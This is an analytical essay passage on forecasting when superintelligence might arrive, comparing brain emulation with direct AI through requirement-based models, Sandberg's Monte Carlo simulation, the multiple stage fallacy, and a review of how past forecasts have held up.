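Anyone who knew when people would meet each requirement could find the date of superintelligence with two rules. A route is complete at the latest of its requirement dates, because it needs all of them. Superintelligence arrives at the earliest of the route dates, because one complete route is enough. If people meet the requirements of route $A$ at times $a_1, a_2, \dots$, and $T_A, T_B, \dots$ are the dates of the routes, then

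$$T_A = \max(a_1, a_2, \dots), \qquad T_E = \min(T_A, T_B, \dots).$$

Suppose that the computer for emulation is ready in 2035, the scan in 2050 and the model in 2070, and that the algorithmic route has enough computing power in 2025 and good enough algorithms in 2045. Each route is complete when its bottleneck, the last requirement to be met, is resolved. Leaving aside the step beyond human level, emulation is therefore complete in 2070 and the algorithmic route in 2045, so superintelligence arrives in 2045. A better microscope that brought the scan forward to 2040 would change neither date, because the scan is not the bottleneck. Solving the modelling problem ten years sooner would bring emulation forward to 2060, but superintelligence would still arrive in 2045.

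### From dates to probabilities

Forecasters can at best estimate how likely each requirement is to be met by a given year. Suppose that each of brain emulation's three requirements has a 50 per cent chance of being met by 2050. The chance that all three will be met by then is 12.5 per cent (0.5³) if they are independent, but 50 per cent if they always succeed or fail together.

The actual figure is probably in between, because some causes affect all three requirements. Suppose there is an even chance that governments fund brain research generously. With generous funding, each requirement has an 80 per cent chance of being met by 2050, and without it, 20 per cent. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three is (0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2, or 26 per cent.

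If the algorithmic route has an independent 40 per cent chance of succeeding by 2050, the chance of superintelligence by then in the first case is 1 − (0.875 × 0.6), or 47.5 per cent, because superintelligence arrives unless both routes fail.

| Emulation's three requirements | Emulation by 2050 | Either route by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Share a source of funding | 26% | 55.6% |
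| Succeed or fail together | 50% | 70% |

A common cause that connects the routes themselves has the opposite effect. If emulation could succeed only in futures where the algorithmic route had also succeeded, adding emulation would leave the total at 40 per cent. Vinge's list of four means to superhuman intelligence had some of this weakness, since the first three depended largely on better computer hardware.

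The two rules apply to actual dates, not to best guesses. Suppose that three independent requirements each have a median date of 2050, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. The route's median date is then 2062, because at least one of the three will probably run late. Similarly, if two independent routes each have a median of 2050 and the same standard deviation, the median date for the first to arrive is 2042. When the uncertainties are more complicated, it is easier to use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random date for each requirement, applies the rules, and repeats this many thousands of times.

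### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied this method to the emulation route. He assumed that emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a way to scan at least one human brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model. Each run of his program goes through these steps:

1. Level of detail. The program picks the level at which scale separation occurs, from a distribution centred around detailed electrophysiology, which is roughly level 5 of the roadmap, with a spread of about one level. The level determines how much computing power, $C$, an emulation needs to run in real time.
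2. Budget. It picks the sum $B$ that the project can spend on computers, between a million and a billion dollars. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so a budget of one to ten million is as probable as one of a hundred million to a billion.
3. Hardware curve. It fits an S-shaped curve, $M(t)$, to past data on computing power per dollar. Before each fit it draws a new sample from the data, in which some points appear twice and others not at all, so every run has a different future for hardware.
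4. Hardware date. The computer is ready when the budget first buys enough power:
$$T_{\text{hardware}} = \min\{t : B \cdot M(t) \ge C\}.$$
If the curve levels off too low, this never happens.
5. Research start. It picks a year, $T_{\text{start}}$, within 30 years of 2014, when serious work on brain-scale scanning begins.
6. Scanning. The scan is ready at $T_{\text{scan}} = T_{\text{start}} + |X|$, where $X$ has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. Sandberg took the decade from projects such as the mapping of the human genome.
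7. Neuroscience. The model is ready at $T_{\text{neuro}} = T_{\text{start}} + Y$, where $Y$ has a standard deviation of 30 years.
8. Arrival. The latest-of rule gives
$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}}, T_{\text{scan}}, T_{\text{neuro}}).$$

In one imaginary run, the emulation needs $10^{22}$ operations per second and the project has a hundred million dollars, so the project must wait until a dollar buys $10^{14}$ operations per second, which happens in 2050. Research starts in 2025. Scanning takes 12 years and is ready in 2037, while the neuroscience takes 31 years and is ready in 2056. Emulation needs all three, so it arrives in 2056, and neuroscience is the bottleneck. Sandberg ran 100,000 such scenarios.

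Scanning and neuroscience share a start date in this model, which makes them somewhat correlated, but hardware is independent of both. Sandberg suggested that a better version would let progress in scanning and neuroscience speed each other up. The budget also covers only computers and leaves out the cost of scanning, although scanning a human brain at the speed of present electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. The model therefore probably understates how often scanning would cause the delay. Sandberg admitted that the results mostly combine his own guesses and need "a great deal of salt".

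### What the dates are conditional on

Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it came by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent of them. In a fifth of all runs, emulation never arrived because the hardware never became good enough.

Those results use computing data from Koh and Magee (2006). Earlier versions of the model used a dataset that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. In a third version, Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with an exponential that never levels off.

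| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of arrivals by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | 0% |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Most runs |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Few runs |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Few runs |

With Nordhaus's data, the computing power a dollar buys levels off in the median run at about $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. A typical budget of 32 million dollars then buys $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations per second, only twice the roadmap's figure for level 5, so it is not surprising that about half the runs fail. With Koh and Magee's data, the median computing power per dollar levels off more than a trillion times higher.

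Nordhaus's data give an earlier median date for emulation but also make emulation less likely. By 2064, emulation has arrived in 40 per cent of all runs with Koh and Magee's data (half of 80 per cent), compared with about 29 per cent with Nordhaus's data, a figure interpolated from the dates in the table. Nordhaus's median is probably earlier partly because the runs with the most demanding requirements never reach emulation and are therefore left out of the calculation. If every run is counted, Nordhaus's data give no median date, because more than half of those runs never reach emulation.

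"Never" here means only that a billion dollars or less will never buy enough computing, and the model does not let budgets grow as the world gets richer. A budget a hundred times larger is equivalent to between six and seven doublings of computing power per dollar, or about 13 years of progress if power doubles every two years. Once computing power per dollar levels off, only a larger budget helps. Sandberg acknowledged that a sufficiently rich civilisation might pay for the computing anyway, and he warned against treating the 20 per cent as a serious estimate of the chance of failure.

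The exponential curve has no ceiling, but it follows the long-run trend in computing and misses the faster growth after 2000, so it puts emulation later. Sandberg wrote that other data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for his main conclusion, that emulation could go from having a negligible chance to being likely within a few decades. It is not true of the dates, because the choice of curve alone moves the median from 2064 to 2115.

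There is a second condition, to which Sandberg did not assign a probability. All the runs assume that emulation is possible, so they leave out futures in which brains are not computable or no scan can capture what matters. If $p$ is the probability that it is possible, the chance of emulation by 2064 is

$$p \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4p.$$

Under the model, someone who puts $p$ at 70 per cent should therefore give emulation a 28 per cent chance of being achieved by 2064. Doubts about $p$ are common. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts, lists as one consideration that it is unclear whether anyone will ever create an emulation.

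Sarma and colleagues leave out both conditions. They write that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated "approximately 50 percent probability" of emulation by 2064, and they cite the 2008 roadmap. The figure matches the median of the model Sandberg published six years later, but that median applies only if emulation arrives. A reader who is certain that emulation is possible would get a 40 per cent probability by 2064 from the model, and a reader who is less certain would get a lower one.

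### Why it matters which requirement comes last

Two runs can produce an emulation in the same year but lead to very different worlds. If hardware is the last requirement met, researchers already know how to scan a brain and build a working model of it, but they can only afford enough computing power for small brains. They can therefore emulate animals first, which gives the public plenty of warning. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If the computing needed grows in proportion and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a budget that covers a mouse emulation will cover a human one about 20 years later. But a government willing to spend a thousand times as much on the human as on the mouse could eliminate nearly all of that delay.

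If neuroscience comes last, there may be much less warning. Sandberg pointed out that a breakthrough could come after society had seen no progress for a long time and stopped paying attention. By then the scans and the computers might have been ready for decades. Researchers would presumably still try the method on animals first, but they would not have to wait long for hardware before trying it on a person.

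A late breakthrough also creates a hardware surplus, which is computing power beyond what one emulation needs when the last other requirement is met. Sandberg calls this "overshoot" and measures it by how many emulations a million dollars can run. In the imaginary run above, a million dollars buys 8 per cent of an emulation in 2056. Suppose instead that the neuroscience takes 55 years and finishes in 2080. If computing power per dollar has doubled every two years until then, a million dollars would run about 330 emulations, and the project's original budget about 33,000. The first successful model could become a large workforce almost at once, or a smaller and faster one. When hardware comes last, there is no surplus, because the project can only just afford its first emulation, which costs between a million and a billion dollars.

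When scanning or neuroscience comes last, most runs in Sandberg's densest cluster have a surplus of less than a thousand, but a million dollars buys at least several billion emulations in a quarter of runs and at least $10^{16}$ in a tenth. Sandberg was unsure how plausible these extreme cases are, and his hardware curves are a good reason to doubt them. In 5 per cent of the curves, a dollar buys more than $3 \times 10^{52}$ operations per second by 2100. He also cites a physical estimate that a computer using single atoms as bits could do up to $10^{40}$ operations per second per kilogram. At that rate, a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of computer. Surpluses in the hundreds or thousands follow from ordinary growth over a few decades, but the astronomical ones probably come from fitting curves to too little data.

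If scanning is the last requirement to be met, the first scans may be scarce while everything else is plentiful. Sandberg expected that a few people's brains might then serve as templates for a great many emulations. The choice of those people would matter much more than if scanning were already cheap.

### Requirements of unknown difficulty

A simulation can combine uncertain dates, but someone has to supply a probability distribution for each one. For scanning, Sandberg could look at earlier projects that scaled up a measurement method. He had no such comparison for neuroscience, because nobody can tell which past projects resemble the problem of interpreting a scan until they understand that problem fairly well. He noted that by then the comparison comes too late to be useful. Breaking the problem into smaller parts may help, but some parts could be just as poorly understood.

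The neuroscience could be easier or harder than Sandberg guessed, so the resulting error could go in either direction, but a delay can affect the arrival date more than an early finish. If the neuroscience is finished ten years before the scan and the computer, finishing it another ten years earlier makes no difference. If it is finished last, each further year of delay postpones the emulation by a year. A forecaster who becomes less certain about the neuroscience without changing the central guess should therefore usually expect a later arrival on average.

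One alternative is to ignore the details and consider only how long people have tried without success. Sarma and colleagues describe a method of this kind that Tom Davidson published in 2021, which he called semi-informative priors. It starts from Laplace's law of succession. If a project has failed $n$ times and nothing else is known about it, the law gives the next attempt a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ attempts is

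$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

Suppose each year counts as one attempt to turn brain scans into accepted emulations. Counting from the worm's connectome in 1986 gives 40 failures by 2026 and a 33 per cent (20/61) chance of success in the next 20 years. Counting from the roadmap in 2008 gives 18 failures and a 51 per cent chance. The second estimate is higher only because it leaves out 22 years of failure.

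Davidson tries to reduce this problem by letting forecasters set the chance of success on the first attempt and decide what counts as an attempt. His central estimates for artificial general intelligence still range from mid-century to the 2030s, depending largely on whether the rapid growth of computing in AI research counts as extra attempts. Sarma and colleagues value the method mainly as a check on forecasts that use detailed models, because it is less likely to share their errors. That seems the right use for it, because it can't distinguish a nearly solved problem from an impossible one if both have had the same number of failures.

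### Missing requirements and missing routes

Lists of requirements are also incomplete. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts of emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, and that the rest may contain the bottleneck. Leaving out a requirement can make a forecast too early but not too late, because the forecast is the latest date on the list, and adding another date can't make it earlier.

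Sandberg's model leaves out several requirements. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists a simulated body and environment as an essential technology alongside scanning, translation and the computer. Simulating these seems unlikely to cause much delay, since a convincing environment needs very little computing compared with the brain. Memory is a more serious omission. Sandberg counted only processing power because he expected storage to be ready many years earlier. But memory determines how many present-day chips an emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues now regard moving data as the main constraint on large simulations.

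Sandberg also left the cost of energy out of the budget, treating energy use as a separate result. In most of his runs, the first emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production in 2010. So in runs where hardware is the last requirement met, the early arrival dates are probably too early.

Alstott is more hopeful about finding bottlenecks than about listing every requirement, and argues that people can predict bottlenecks even from noisy forecasts. This is plausible when one requirement lags far behind the rest. If it is forecast to arrive forty years after the others, errors of ten years in each date will not change which one comes last. Identifying the bottleneck also helps researchers decide where to work, since only progress there brings the route's date forward immediately.

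Omitting a route causes the opposite error. Another route can never delay superintelligence, so leaving one out can only make a forecast too late. For example, Eth (2017) counts neuromorphic AI as a third major path to human-level AI and says that other paths exist. Neuromorphic AI borrows key features of the brain's architecture without copying any one brain. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) compares the two kinds of omission to unseen paths through a foggy forest and unseen boulders that block them.

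The two errors need not cancel. In the first row of the earlier table, the chance of superintelligence by 2050 was 47.5 per cent. Adding a third independent route with a 20 per cent chance raises this to 58 per cent. Adding a fourth independent requirement to emulation instead, with a 50 per cent chance, lowers the original figure only to 43.8 per cent, because emulation contributed little to the total and omitted requirements matter most on the route that is likely to finish first.

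### The multiple stage fallacy

A sceptic can list ten things that emulation needs, give each a 70 per cent chance, and multiply the chances to get less than 3 per cent. Yudkowsky calls the mistakes behind many such arguments the multiple stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes the charge and replies to it. Yudkowsky's two examples were the statistician Nate Silver's forecast about the stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and Kaufman's own estimate of how likely cryonics was to work. Cryonics is preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

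Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. They should estimate the chance of each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, because success is evidence about the world. In the example with shared funding, each requirement has a 50 per cent chance at the outset. Once researchers meet the first, generous funding looks more likely, and the chance of meeting the second rises to 68 per cent. After two successes, the chance of meeting the third is about 76 per cent. Multiplying these three chances gives the correct answer, 26 per cent, while multiplying the original figures gives 12.5 per cent. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule adjust too little when they only imagine the earlier successes.

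He also complains that people overlook alternative ways to reach a stage, and that they avoid extreme probabilities. The second habit lets anyone push an estimate towards zero by adding stages, which will tempt a sceptic who wants a low number. If a forecaster splits a step with a 50 per cent chance into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 71 per cent. Giving each part 50 per cent would halve the estimate with no new evidence.

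Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in his original post said. For example, he gave only a small chance that running an emulation of him would be too expensive, because a world able to create one would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He had considered physical revival as an alternative to emulation, but put its chance below 0.1 per cent. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that his first version had too many stages for "other" failures, and that it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier stages have succeeded.

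His broader defence is that the method usually works. Businesses estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and they do better this way than by guessing the total. This defence is weaker for emulation, because businesses can measure how many people abandon a purchase at each step, while no comparable data exist for the stages of emulating a brain. But the multiplication is valid if the probabilities are conditional and every stage is necessary. The fallacy lies in the probability estimates, which can be checked, for example, by merging several stages and asking whether the combined estimate still seems right.

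Sandberg's model avoids the worst of this problem because it combines only three dates and does not require a probability at each stage. But it still treats hardware as independent of scanning and neuroscience. If the same surge of investment would advance all three, this assumption makes its dates somewhat too late.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who lists ten independent routes to superintelligence and gives each only a 20 per cent chance gets an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and an enthusiast can raise that figure by splitting one route into several that would all fail for the same reason. Detailed scenarios can also make superintelligence seem too likely, even without any arithmetic. Sarma and colleagues report sceptics' complaint that every step in a story can sound plausible when the story as a whole is not. Defenders answer that a detailed scenario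 at least makes critics say which step they reject. Both points are reasonable, but a critic who gives each of ten steps a 90 per cent chance has no single step to reject and can still put the chance of all ten at only 35 per cent.

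## How dated forecasts for the two routes have held up

Some forecasts for the two routes are now old enough to check. The emulation forecasts come mainly from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap and from Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives current estimates for emulation, based on the report on the state of the field that Schons wrote with Zanichelli and others. The AI forecasts come from Bostrom's 1998 paper, a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, Cotra's 2020 report, and a larger survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023.

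| Route | Made | Forecast | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 2005 | Blue Brain: an accurate model of a 10,000-neuron column of cortex in two to three years | Announced in 2007, published in 2015 |
| Emulation | 2008 | Roadmap: a million dollars buys $10^{18}$ FLOP/s by 2019 on a fast trend, or by 2042 on a slow one | Fast date missed, slow date on course |
| Emulation | 2008 | Roadmap: human emulation possible before mid-century, if level 5 is detailed enough | Open |
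| Emulation | 2009 | Markram: a simulated human brain within ten years | Missed |
| Emulation | 2025 | Schons: a fly or larval fish in three to eight years | Open |
| Emulation | 2025 | Schons: a mouse in the mid-2030s and a human in the late 2040s, if all goes well | Open |
| AI | 1998 | Bostrom: supercomputers reach $10^{14}$ operations per second in 2004–2008 and $10^{17}$ in 2015–2024 | Met in 2005 and 2018 |
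| AI | 1998 | Bostrom: enough neuroscience to copy the brain's methods by about 2012 | Missed |
| AI | 1998 | Bostrom: a case for superhuman AI by 2033 | Open |
| AI | 2013 | Müller and Bostrom's survey: even chance of human-level AI by 2040 | Open |
| AI | 2020 | Cotra: even chance of transformative AI by about 2050 | Open; she moved it to 2040 in 2022 |
| AI | 2023 | Grace's survey: even chance by 2047 of machines that beat people at every task | Open |

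Apart from Markram's, the forecasts that have been resolved all concern a component or a single project. Every forecast of when human-level or superhuman AI will arrive is still unresolved, so the record is better evidence of how well people predict requirements than of how well they predict the end state.

### The roadmap's hardware dates

Sandberg and Bostrom found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers, and they projected both trends forward. In 2026 a million dollars buys about 33 H100 chips at $30,000 each, which together do $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. An emulation with simple spiking neurons needs about 450 times as much. At the slower rate, a million dollars would buy that much in another 17 years, in 2043, so the cautious forecast of 2042 looks very good.

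The faster trend seems to have the wrong starting point. Its first entry lists $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for \$1 million in 2008, but the footnote cites the supercomputer Roadrunner, which cost about \$100 million.

Sandberg and Bostrom also projected that, on the slow trend, a billion-dollar project could buy $10^{18}$ FLOP/s in 2023. The American supercomputer Frontier passed that speed in 2022 for about $600 million. The same trend gives 2049 for the more detailed level 5 emulation, which fits their claim about mid-century. The hardware may arrive earlier than that, because later estimates suggest that 10,000 to 40,000 H100s could run a detailed emulation, and those chips would cost between $300 million and $1.2 billion today.

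The forecast that a million dollars would buy 8,000 terabytes of memory by 2019 was too optimistic. At that year's price of roughly $4 a gigabyte, a million dollars bought about 250 terabytes.

The roadmap's forecast of what would hold emulation back was half right. It listed computing power and funding for large scanning facilities, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". That data includes scans, but also recordings from living brains, which the roadmap had not listed as a requirement.

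### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram's team started Blue Brain with IBM in 2005. Bostrom reported at the time that the team planned to model a column of cortex with 10,000 detailed neurons and up to 100 million synapses, and later the whole brain. The team announced the end of the first phase in 2007. Its full account, in 2015, described a model of 31,000 neurons in a young rat's cortex. The team placed the neurons by statistical rules and inferred the synapses from where the branches came close together, rather than tracing the connections in any one rat, so the phrase "accurate replica" overstated the goal.

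In a 2009 lecture, Markram promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recalls that his promise "traveled around the world". By 2019, no one had simulated a human brain of any kind. In 2023, the Digital Twin Brain simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but the neurons were far simpler than those Markram had in mind.

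The European Union took up related goals in 2013 with the Human Brain Project, planning to spend about €1 billion over a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and its new leaders turned to shared databases and computing tools. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. The largest Blue Brain model that Schons mentions has 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of a rat's brain.

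Schons thinks that calling these projects failures overlooks the tools and data they produced. That is fair to the scientists, but the forecasts still failed. Markram set a date for simulating the whole brain before anyone had a wiring diagram of even a fly's brain. He based the date on a plan to scale up a simulation whose main inputs did not exist.

### Flies, mice and people

Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish would cost about $100 million. His budget includes $50 million for mapping some fifty brains, $25 million for recording their activity beforehand and $10 million for a virtual body and related experiments. He expects to need further experiments on the growth and pruning of synapses and on the effects of neuromodulators, but declines to guess their cost. These are among the least understood parts of an emulation, so $100 million is closer to a minimum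 than a central estimate.

The date also depends on funding, a condition the Allen Institute's article left out when it repeated the range of three to eight years in May 2026. If nobody funds the work, the forecast could fail in 2033, and we would learn nothing about the science from that.

In his Asimov Press essay, Schons gives optimistic and conservative dates for emulating larger brains. The conservative dates are 10 to 20 years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for the human, which puts human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. That range includes the 2064 median from Sandberg's model. Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions, though either could cost ten times more. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not be copies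 of anyone.

His estimate for human emulation assumes that prices will fall. At current microscope and storage prices, he calculates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he expects the whole emulation to cost by the 2040s.

Recording is further behind. In the 1980s, electrodes could follow about five neurons at 200 samples a second, or 1,000 data points a second. Optical methods now follow a million neurons at about 20 samples a second, or 20 million data points a second. Recording every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would require 14 billion, 700 times more. If capacity grows fivefold per decade, the long-run rate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, reaching that level will take about 40 years. Schons's dates for the mouse therefore depend on researchers learning to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which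 he admits "might fail entirely".

### Moving medians and their definitions

Bostrom's hardware forecasts held up well, but the neuroscience he expected by 2012 never came, and AI advanced without it. He had also argued that AI stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s because its computers were only about as powerful as an insect's brain. He quoted Moravec's explanation that computing became much cheaper but researchers' budgets shrank just as fast, so they went from using $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The later success of neural networks on faster chips supports the view that weak hardware had held AI back.

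Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches might contribute most. None of the most-cited AI authors who replied picked emulation, while 46 per cent of the participants at AGI conferences did. Progress since then has favoured the most-cited authors' view, but only about 30 of the hundred replied, and they had spent their careers on other approaches.

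Cotra's median forecast moved ten years earlier in two years, partly because of evidence that neural networks kept improving with scale and partly because she lowered the bar to include AI that could automate AI research. A reader who compares only the two dates will overestimate how much she learned about the pace of progress.

Definitions matter even more in surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. They attribute the gap to the time needed for economic deployment, but the survey had asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could also do every job, so the two answers should be close. Neither median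 deserves much weight, because respondents evidently had no settled view and the survey is three years old.

More recent forecasts disagree just as widely. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system, which under the site's rules must pass a long conversational test and assemble a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports medians of 2050 from experts and 2047 from forecasters with strong records. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert considered 80 per cent likely, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent.

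### What AI systems can do now

Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking the length of tasks AI can complete on its own and the amount of AI research it automates, instead of a single arrival date.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the first as a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. That is at least eight doublings in three years, or one every four to five months. At that pace, the horizon would reach two working weeks about ten months later, in early 2027.

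This extrapolation has weaknesses. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short. A model that fails half the time still needs supervision. Software can also check the results of these tasks, whereas much research has unclear goals and disputed results.

For the second indicator, the public has to rely mostly on what the companies report. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

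An independent test gave less favorable results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the result fits the companies' own figures, in which AI does much of the work and people choose the problems and judge the answers.

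### Predictions that look alike

*The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) drew on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, and failed predictions closely resembled those still open. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback and can divide a problem into parts, but people who predict the arrival of AI usually have neither advantage.

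The 2023 survey's median was 24 years ahead, Schons's optimistic date for human emulation was about 23, and Cotra's revised median was 18. Forecasts in that range can be correct, but the dates alone give no reason to trust these three more than the forecasts that failed.

Armstrong and his co-authors rated the emulation roadmap above most predictions because it broke the problem into parts and stated its assumptions. The record supports that rating, since readers can now check the parts separately and see that the roadmap's slow hardware trend held, its memory forecast failed, and it gave too little attention to recording. Markram's promise lacks such detail. But even though the roadmap is easy to correct, emulation may still take a long time to achieve.

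### Why the route without a list moved faster

Emulation has fallen behind direct AI despite its clear list of requirements. The computing used in the largest AI training runs grows about fourfold every year, so it grows as much in 14 months as neural recording does in a decade.

Money explains why the gap between the two routes widened better than why it opened, because AI attracted most of its money after it had produced results. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, emulation receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions, about ten thousand times as much. This difference in funding is recent. AlexNet, the neural network that started the current AI boom, ran on two chips made for video games in 2012. A year later, the Human Brain Project began with a promised billion euros.

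Commercial demand explains more of the early difference. AI researchers inherited cheap, powerful chips because people wanted better video games, but there was no similar consumer demand for electron microscopes. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that every step towards superintelligence would bring "enormous economic payoffs", and this has proved one of his best predictions. Even a poor translation program is useful to tourists, but a fly emulation that is 80 per cent accurate has hardly any customers. Schons hopes, however, that models of honeybees and mosquitoes will eventually pay for themselves.

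Feedback seems the strongest explanation, partly because it helps explain the other two. An AI developer can train a small model in days, measure its errors and try again, judging only the output and not whether the model works like a brain. Emulation researchers also have to reproduce what causes the output, and each attempt uses up an animal. In 2019, one team began a project to record and then scan the same larval zebrafish. The team needed hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million, and was still correcting the wiring diagram when Schons described the project. OpenWorm was worse off because its contributors depended on other laboratories' data and, as its former leader Stephen Larson explained in 2021, could not decide what anyone measured next.

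A clear list of what to build does little to fix this, because it doesn't help researchers find out quickly whether they have built it correctly. More money could help by paying for many attempts at once. The Human Brain Project is only weak evidence against that, since it spread its budget over many institutions and spent much of it on other goals.

Luck also played a part. Armstrong and his co-authors distinguished between progress that comes from steady work and progress that needs new insight, and emulation looked like the route that mostly needed steady work. AI then improved for years through larger models and more data, using a learning method that Bostrom had thought would not scale. Nobody had shown in advance that this would happen. The outcome was not a complete surprise, though, because the most-cited AI authors had expected their own approaches to do better than emulation.

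The algorithmic route has advanced faster so far, but its luck may not last. It could stall at its final requirement if learning from experience over months, or judging open-ended research, needs an idea that nobody has had. Emulation would then have decades to catch up as microscopes continue to improve, and it might still finish first.

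## How progress on one route changes the other

AI developers can use what researchers learn about brains, AI can do much of the work of emulating a brain, and emulation and direct AI both need money, people and chips. The simplest forecasts ignore these links and treat the two routes as independent. Accounting for the links makes forecasting harder. They also matter to anyone deciding whether to fund emulation, a question that people concerned about AI risk have disputed since at least 2009.

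### Brain-like AI before any emulation

Neuromorphic AI here means algorithms that borrow principles from the brain without copying a particular brain, though engineers also use "neuromorphic" for chips whose circuits imitate neurons. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared neuromorphic AI with emulation and with "de novo" AI, which programmers build from scratch.

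| Pathway | Main requirements | Eth's view of its safety |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | Computing power, AI research | Somebody has to teach it human values, but its design is fairly orderly |
| Neuromorphic AI | Computing power, a conceptual understanding of the brain | The least safe, because it is messy and lacks human safeguards such as compassion |
| Emulation | More computing power, detailed neuroscience, tiny probes for living brains | Probably the safest, because it has the values of the person copied |

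On this view, AI becomes less safe as it becomes more brain-like, until it resembles a particular person's brain closely enough to share that person's values. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and emulation. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they might not be as safe as Eth's argument for emulation assumes.

Neuromorphic AI could easily come before brain emulation, because an emulation needs every part of the brain that matters, while an AI developer can use whichever parts researchers have worked out. If neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns but not how hormones affect it, they couldn't emulate a person, but a developer could copy the learning rule and use ordinary training for everything else.

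This possibility seems to have changed some minds. Anna Salamon says in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants at a workshop held with the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulation would be a safer way into AGI. Participants at a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit were more cautious. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser reported that participants thought work on emulation was likely to produce neuromorphic AI first. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if de novo AI came first, yet their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation, because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. Muehlhauser agreed that the same reasoning counts against accelerating de novo AI.

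One reader of the report objected that simulated neurons are no closer to a brain-like AI than transistors are to an ordinary one, because someone still has to work out how to connect them. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of the example a developer needs to understand. The workshop's estimates are also the opinions of a small group brought together by an AI-risk organisation.

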